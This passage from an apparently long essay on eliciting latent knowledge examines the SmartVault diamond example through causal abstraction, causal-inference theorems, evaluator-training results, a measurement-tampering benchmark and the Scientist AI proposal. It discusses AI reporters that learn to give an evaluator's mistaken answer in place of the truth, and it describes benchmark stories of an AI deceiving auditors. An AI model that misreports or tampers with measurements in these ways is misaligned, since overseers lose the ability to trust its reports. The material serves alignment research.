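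*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), which appeared a month later, reviews the evidence for the restriction. It reports that no pretrained large language model is known to encode a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers have found clearly non-linear encodings in small networks trained to repeat sequences. It also relates the choice of maps to the question of which operations on a network should count as evidence of an abstraction.

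Linear maps aren't always safe, however. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some of them can link causally unrelated features so that they imitate the variable the researchers are looking for. In one of its tasks, such a map made it seem that the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations, the safest maps, failed to find meaningful variables in tasks that needed more flexibility, and more flexible maps were more likely to find spurious variables.

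In the vault, simplicity may well favour the right meaning of D. Tracking the diamond's location is useful to a predictor in many ways, but working out what a guard would have said is of little use on a day when nobody goes in. On such a day, a map that returned "a guard would report a diamond" would itself have to simulate the guard, which is much more complicated than reading off a location.

This argument works best when the predictor has a compact representation of the diamond. If it represents the world as cells or fields, the map for "a diamond is there" may be so long that simulating a human is simpler. So I expect a preference for simple maps to help most where the ontology mismatch is mild, which is also where a direct translator was easiest to train.

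### More interventions and known cases

The developers can also rule out wrong meanings by varying other variables besides I. If they also send in a laboratory technician, whose test a fake passes with probability only 0.05, "a guard would report a diamond" no longer explains all the reports, because on about 13 days in 1,000 the guard would report a diamond and the technician wouldn't.

But "a technician would report a diamond" does explain the reports, if we allow that guards make mistakes. It differs from the intended meaning on about one day in 1,000, compared with 14 in 1,000 for the guard's version. Each better test brings the best-fitting wrong meaning closer to the intended one, which helps an owner who faces ordinary thieves. Better tests don't help with thefts that defeat every test, because the reports in those cases still match the wrong meaning instead of the intended one.

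Developers can also change the circumstances. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) points out that the environment in which someone learns an abstraction affects how well it holds elsewhere, and that Beckers and Halpern's stricter definition requires a match in every one of infinitely many environments. The arbitrary relabelling fails this stricter test. If the thieves run out of fakes, the guard should never again report a missing diamond as present. The relabelled version still calls the diamond "gone" on 14 days when she reports it present, so it no longer fits. The technician's version still fits because, without fakes, it agrees with the truth.

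The remaining suggestion is to anchor the map to cases whose meaning we already know. We could identify I with the lamp that sends the guards in, and R with a recording from the microphone at the door. Sutter and colleagues similarly fixed the meaning of the network's inputs and outputs in advance, and their theorem still holds. Anchoring I and R, at the two ends of the graph, does not fix what D, in the middle, is mapped to.

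We could anchor D itself by staging thefts. Suppose the developers replace the diamond with a fake 50 times and label every scene "gone". A guard would report a diamond in about 35 of those scenes, so the labels clearly rule out her version of D. A technician would report one in only two or three, and in none if the developers use only fakes that the laboratory can detect. As with the trusted human who operates the vault and labels the results, the developers can train the map only on tricks that the labeller knows.

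The failure on unfamiliar names suggests a further check. The developers could hold back whole categories of theft, fit the map on the rest and test it on the ones they held back. A map that had memorised its training scenes would probably fail, and they could discard it. But a map for "a technician would report a diamond" should pass whenever the laboratory can detect the held-back thefts. It would go wrong only on thefts the laboratory can't detect, which the developers can't label unless they committed them themselves.

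## Whether training can give the AI a correct model of inspections

Even a perfect map between the owner's variables and the predictor's only translates what the predictor's model implies about inspections, so if the model is wrong about what happens when someone enters the vault, the answer will be wrong too. The predictor learns this model in training, and on most training days nobody inspected the vault.

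### What records leave open

*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) sorts causal questions into three levels: questions about observations, interventions and counterfactuals. Complete answers at one level settle every question at the levels below. The reverse almost never holds, according to the causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues published in 2022. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises the theorem as showing that, for almost all causal models, observational data are not enough to determine interventional and counterfactual quantities.

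*Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) proves that if people take an action on some occasions but not all, the records always fit more than one account of what would happen if they took it every time. In the original vault example, the guards go in on 135 of 1,000 days and find the diamond on 45. The records contain no report for the other 865 days, so P(R=1 | do(I=1)) could be anywhere from 0.045, if the guards would have found the diamond on none of those days, to 0.91, if they would have found it on all of them. The true value is 0.90, but a predictor could forecast the logs perfectly and still imply 0.045.

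Assumptions can narrow this range. Suppose the camera never misses a real diamond, and thieves fool it in half of thefts whether or not the alarm rings. The camera shows an empty stand on 5 quiet days, so it must have missed about 5 more quiet thefts, which leaves 855 quiet days with the diamond in place. Adding the 45 days from the guards' visits gives 900 days, or 0.90 of the total. But we can't confirm from the logs that thieves fool the camera equally often on quiet days, because nobody went in to check on those days.

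Inspections triggered by a coin flip give 0.90 without this assumption, but they don't settle every counterfactual. Suppose inspectors find the diamond missing on 10% of inspected days, and a van leaves the building on 10% of uninspected afternoons. Guards lock the gate during an inspection, so no van leaves on an inspected afternoon. Today nobody inspected and a van left. If the van carries stolen goods, an inspector would have found the diamond missing. If it collects the laundry and happens never to come on the day of a theft, she would have found the diamond in place. The probability that she would have reported "present" on a day when a van left could therefore be anything from 0 to 1. More coin flips can't narrow this range, because no day provides both a van and a report.

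### Agents that cope with changed circumstances

Good forecasts of ordinary days therefore don't show that a system understands inspections. Making good decisions when circumstances change is stronger evidence. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it adapts well to a large enough set of changes.

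The agent sees some information, makes one decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. Before it decides, someone may change the environment by a local intervention, which alters one variable in a way that doesn't depend on the values of the others. Examples are setting the variable to a fixed value and adding 1 to its current value. The change may also be a mixture, which applies one intervention or another at random with known probabilities. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't practise in the new circumstances. If it makes the best decision after every such change, its decisions determine the graph and the probabilities for all the variables that affect the payoff.

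A simplified case in the vault shows how decisions can reveal a probability. An agent earns 1 for correctly guessing the inspector's report. The owner announces that she will send an inspector in with probability q, and will otherwise fix the report at "absent". If the agent thinks an inspector sent in would report "present" with probability 0.9, it should expect a report of "present" with probability 0.9q. Its best guess therefore changes from "absent" to "present" when q passes about 0.556, where 0.9q equals 0.5. Anyone who sees the agent switch there can divide 0.5 by 0.556 to recover the agent's probability of about 0.9. Richens and Everitt's proof uses many such switching points to reconstruct the whole model.

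The theorem doesn't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because the best decisions after interventions already contain information about interventions. It also doesn't show that training will produce an agent that makes those decisions. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent rewarded in many environments has an incentive to learn a causal model, but can't learn one that its training data don't determine. If the guards' logs are compatible with both 0.045 and 0.91, training on those logs alone can't guarantee good decisions when someone forces an inspection.

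The theorem also makes demanding assumptions. The agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its payoff, and the best decision must depend on how likely the environment's different states are. The agent must also decide well under local interventions on every environment variable. Even when these assumptions hold, the theorem fails in rare cases, such as when a variable changes only how widely the payoff varies and not its average. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best, the recovered model is approximate and may omit weak causal links. The SmartVault's planner violates the first assumption because it acts on the vault, although Friedl and colleagues cite Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), who partly extend the theorem to such cases.

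There are two further gaps for the inspection definition. First, the recovered model is only a graph with probabilities, so it leaves many counterfactuals open. Second, the model is expressed in the variables we use to describe the changes. To recover the part about the diamond, we have to tell the agent "the diamond is gone" and see how it decides. An agent that responds correctly must already connect those words with whatever it uses to represent the vault. Richens and Everitt hope that developers can extract interpretable causal models from capable systems, but in the vault example developers would first need an agent that understood the owner's variables.

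### Agents that pursue long goals

A sequel, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replaces changed environments with varied goals. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable, so δ measures how far it may fall short. Offering it a choice between two incompatible goals reveals which it has the better chance of achieving. From many such choices, one can estimate the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another state. The error is at most

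√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an agent handles goals of 101 steps but succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most 0.06 when P is 0.9. So even an agent that often fails must have a fairly accurate model if it can handle long goals. But for a rare event with a P of 0.001, the bound is about 0.006, which is six times P. The agent might therefore have no useful estimate of how often a rare kind of theft succeeds.

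This result requires a finite environment whose laws don't change, in which every state is reachable from every other and the agent sees the whole state. The vault fails the last condition because its predictor sees only what sensors record. It may also fail the reachability condition, since a diamond that thieves have cut up may never return to its stand. Richens and colleagues also prove that the result doesn't extend to agents optimal only for immediate results, because their choices give no useful information about the probabilities.

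### Rewarding the evaluator's answer

Even if training gives the AI a correct model of inspections, the AI may not report what that model implies. Friedl and colleagues study this possibility using their distinction between truthful answers and honest answers, which give the AI's own best guess.

They use football referees to show how the two can differ. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats a mistaken offside call. Another has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes that someone has bribed them, so he ignores a correct report. Both referees are honest but wrong. A better model would help only the second, because the first lacks the necessary information.

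Friedl and colleagues use Richens and Everitt's result to prove that honest and truthful answers coincide for a sufficiently capable AI whose observations determine the answer. The vault's telltale motor log doesn't meet that condition, because the diamond is still there on one of the six days with that log. Even with a perfect model, the AI's honest answer on that day, "gone", would be false.

During training, an evaluator gives her best guess about the variable, and the AI scores 1 if its answer matches hers and 0 otherwise. Theorem 5.1 concerns an evaluator who makes learnable mistakes, meaning that, given what the AI observes, the most probable truth differs from her most probable verdict. On the six days with the telltale log, an evaluator who sees only the video always says "present". An AI that also says "present" scores 6, while one that honestly says "gone" scores 0. So every AI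 that does as well as possible in training gives the evaluator's answer. The proof also assumes that the AI believes something else. This assumption relies on Richens and Everitt's theorem, which requires the AI to be competent under all local interventions, including ones outside training.

Theorem 5.2 covers the case where the evaluator's mistakes are absent from training but still occur elsewhere. Suppose developers remove every day with the telltale log from training, so that the evaluator's best guess is always correct there. The objectives "give the true value" and "match the evaluator" then reward the same answers throughout training, so an AI that pursues either one is equally successful. They reward different answers only when the telltale log appears. A training strategy that doesn't distinguish between equally successful AIs may therefore produce either.

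The theorem depends heavily on the word "indifferent", which the paper uses to mean that, as far as the developers can tell, training might produce either AI. Real training methods are more likely to produce some AIs than others, for example those that use simpler computations. The theorem would not apply to developers who could show that their method favours honest answers, but they would need evidence beyond good scores in training.

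### When the evaluator goes and looks

In Friedl and colleagues, the example nearest to an evaluator inspecting the vault to label the answers is the discovery of Neptune. Astronomers had inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. In the paper's diagrams, the telescope adds an arrow into the variable for Galle's decision, so he has more information when he makes it. The telescope isn't a do-operation on the solar system, and Neptune moves as it would have without him.

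This is a good model of an inspection that disturbs nothing. But a guard's visit may also alert thieves or set off a trapdoor, so we need both the extra arrow to the evaluator and an intervention on the vault, do(I=1). The paper treats changes of environment as interventions, so it can represent the second part. However, its questions are only about the values of variables, and on a day when nobody inspects, what an inspector would have reported isn't the value of any variable in the diagram.

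Suppose the developers train a reporter only on days with an accurate inspection. Three rules for answering earn the same reward:

| Rule for answering | Inspected, diamond there | Inspected, diamond gone | Not inspected, camera fooled | Not inspected, camera fooled, thieves would return it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the diamond is there | present | gone | gone | gone |
| What an inspector would report | present | gone | gone | present |
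| What the evaluator will end up believing | present | gone | present | present |

Training on real inspections would reject a reporter that always relied on the camera, because it would be wrong on about 50 of every 1,000 randomly inspected days. But training would not reject the rule in the last row, because that rule uses the inspection when there is one and the video when there isn't.

Developers can remove that rule by making the reporter answer before the coin flip that determines whether there will be an inspection. The reporter then can't tell which days will be inspected, and only inspected days provide labels. If it answers with what the evaluator would believe after an ordinary day, it loses reward whenever an inspector discovers that thieves have fooled the camera.

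The remaining two rules no longer tie. If thieves who see a guard would return the diamond with probability 0.8, an inspection after a theft usually produces the label "present", even though the diamond was gone when the reporter answered. Training therefore favours the inspector's report over the truth, as in Theorem 5.1. The same happens with a fake that passes a glance with probability 0.7. If the inspector instead uses a laboratory test that the fake passes with probability 0.05, the most probable verdict is "gone", which is true, so the problem disappears in the paper's sense. Random inspections therefore train the reporter to follow the inspection definition even where it is wrong.

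Theorem 5.2 still applies to methods of theft that never occurred on an inspected day. A planner that searches for new plans is likely to find such methods.

### One list of variables for everyone

Friedl and colleagues set ontology mismatch aside, so D appears in both the real model and the AI's throughout. They also assume that each question refers to a variable in a shared language. The theorems therefore show that ELK is hard even without a mismatch, but they can't be used to decide whether the variables should come from the owner's graph or the predictor's.

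The paper suggests relaxing this assumption with games of incomplete information, in which the participants may hold different models of the situation. It points to a formalism by Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in which the evaluator could also have a mistaken model. At present she has limited information but reasons from the correct model. Separate models could represent an owner who describes the world in terms of diamonds and a predictor that represents it in terms of fields. But that alone wouldn't determine which of the predictor's states count as "the diamond is there".

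### A benchmark with a diamond in it

An earlier paper, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), tested the training problem where the researchers knew the truth. It introduced four text datasets. Each example comes with several imperfect measurements of an outcome, and the task is to tell real successes from cases where something has tampered with all the measurements.

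One set consists of short computer programs based on the SmartVault. Each program puts a diamond in a vault, after which a "protector" takes one to four actions and a "robber" takes three to five. Three checks follow: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and the vault passes the other two checks because the protector has altered it.

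The researchers wrote 29 easy templates for actions, which never make the checks pass without a diamond, and 76 hard ones. The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs that use only easy templates and 20,000 untrusted programs that may use both kinds. All the checks pass in 10,000 of the untrusted programs, but the diamond is gone in 2,000 of those. A model that learned to predict the checks would treat these 2,000 fakes like the 8,000 real cases. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen real case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen fake, so guessing gives 0.5.

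On most of the four sets, the techniques that Roger and colleagues tried beat simple baselines but didn't reach the best possible performance. They also showed that in the diamond set, a model trained on the true labels can easily tell whether the diamond is there. So the main difficulty in that set is getting a model to report whether the diamond is there when the available labels reward something else.

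Another dataset comes closer to the inspection definition. GPT-4 wrote stories in which an AI plans to reach a profit target, sometimes by deceiving its auditors. The researchers then asked GPT-4 what an auditor would find by checking the bank's website, telephoning the bank and analysing the transactions. They also asked, separately, whether the account would really contain the money. In 13% of the 3,825 training examples, GPT-4 answered that all three inspections would indicate success but that the account would not contain the money.

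These results are from 2023 and are little guide to what current systems can do. The benchmark also avoids ontology mismatch, because the programs contain an object that the researchers named "Diamond". Friedl and colleagues call for more benchmarks of this kind. They also call for tests on models that researchers have deliberately given hidden knowledge, citing 2024 work by Mallen and colleagues on "quirky" language models.

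### Variables named by sentences

Another approach is to build the AI so that its variables have human names from the start. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and others, proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. To keep goals from emerging, the paper suggested training the system on an objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the real world, or restricting it to counterfactual questions.

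In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues proposed a fuller design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Every meaningful statement, such as "The diamond is in the vault at noon", has its own variable, which is 1 if the statement is true. The system starts with prior probabilities over causal models that connect these variables, and training aims to give it the probabilities that follow from conditioning on a fixed set of data.

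The data include direct measurements as facts, but include a guard's report only as a record of what he said, such as "the guard said at 12:11 that the diamond was there". When the system explains such a record, it must treat whether the claim is true as a separate, unobserved variable.

This treats an inspection as evidence about the diamond, whereas under the inspection definition an inspector's report would determine the answer. Suppose the diamond is gone on five out of six days when the telltale log appears, and the thieves always leave a fake that passes a glance with probability 0.7. If the log appears and a guard glances at the stand and reports a diamond, the probability that it is real rises only from 1/6 to 1/(1 + 5 × 0.7), or about 0.22.

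Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to systems that aren't agents, including Scientist AI. They are right that the label "agent" makes no difference, since their mathematics covers anything that turns information into answers. But Theorems 5.1 and 5.2, as written, don't cover the July design, because they assume that training rewards agreement with an evaluator. In the July design, an evaluator's mistakes would enter the data as things she said. The training objective also has a single best solution, so a system that reports the facts and one that imitates her can't both be optimal.

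Even a single best solution doesn't determine what the variable "the diamond is there" means. Depending on the prior, the variable might instead track what a laboratory technician would report, as can also happen with causal abstraction. Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough data and computation, the system won't confidently exclude the intended reading. They describe this as an unproven premise to be tested.

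They defend the assumption by arguing that a wrong meaning explains the evidence less simply. The variable has to fit paraphrases, translations, measurements and the claims of many speakers at once. In the vault example, this could work when thefts have other consequences, such as stolen diamonds turning up at auctions. "The diamond was gone" would then explain both the missing stone and the sale, while "a technician would have reported it missing" would fail for thefts that fooled the technician. When a theft leaves no recognised trace, the right meaning has to generalise from thefts that left one.

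Named variables don't supply missing causal knowledge. Suppose the system has only logs of guards who answer alarms, and two causal models fit them equally well. The first implies that a forced inspection would find the diamond with probability 0.90, and the second implies 0.045. If the prior favours the first by nine to one, the system's answer is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.045, or about 0.81. More logs of the same kind won't change it. Bengio and colleagues call an answer honest if it approximates the probabilities that follow from the prior and the data, and they acknowledge that those probabilities can be wrong.

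The design uses do-operations mainly for the system's own published predictions, so that it can forecast their effects without treating them as evidence about the past. The paper acknowledges that its formal language doesn't yet include such questions. But an owner wouldn't need do(I=1) to ask about the diamond. If the diamond variable has its intended meaning, she can ask about it directly. If it doesn't, "a guard inspects the vault" may have the wrong meaning too.

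Bengio and colleagues say that their design only partially mitigates the ELK problem, because the network might hold beliefs that it can't express as statements. They also haven't provided an algorithm for sorting raw data into facts and claims. One test they propose compares answers about a fact with answers about what someone says. Developers could stage thefts in which a fake replaces the diamond, then ask a trained system whether the diamond is there and whether a guard would say it is. A system that always gave the same answer to both questions would fail, but one that passed could still confuse the diamond's presence with what a better inspector would report.
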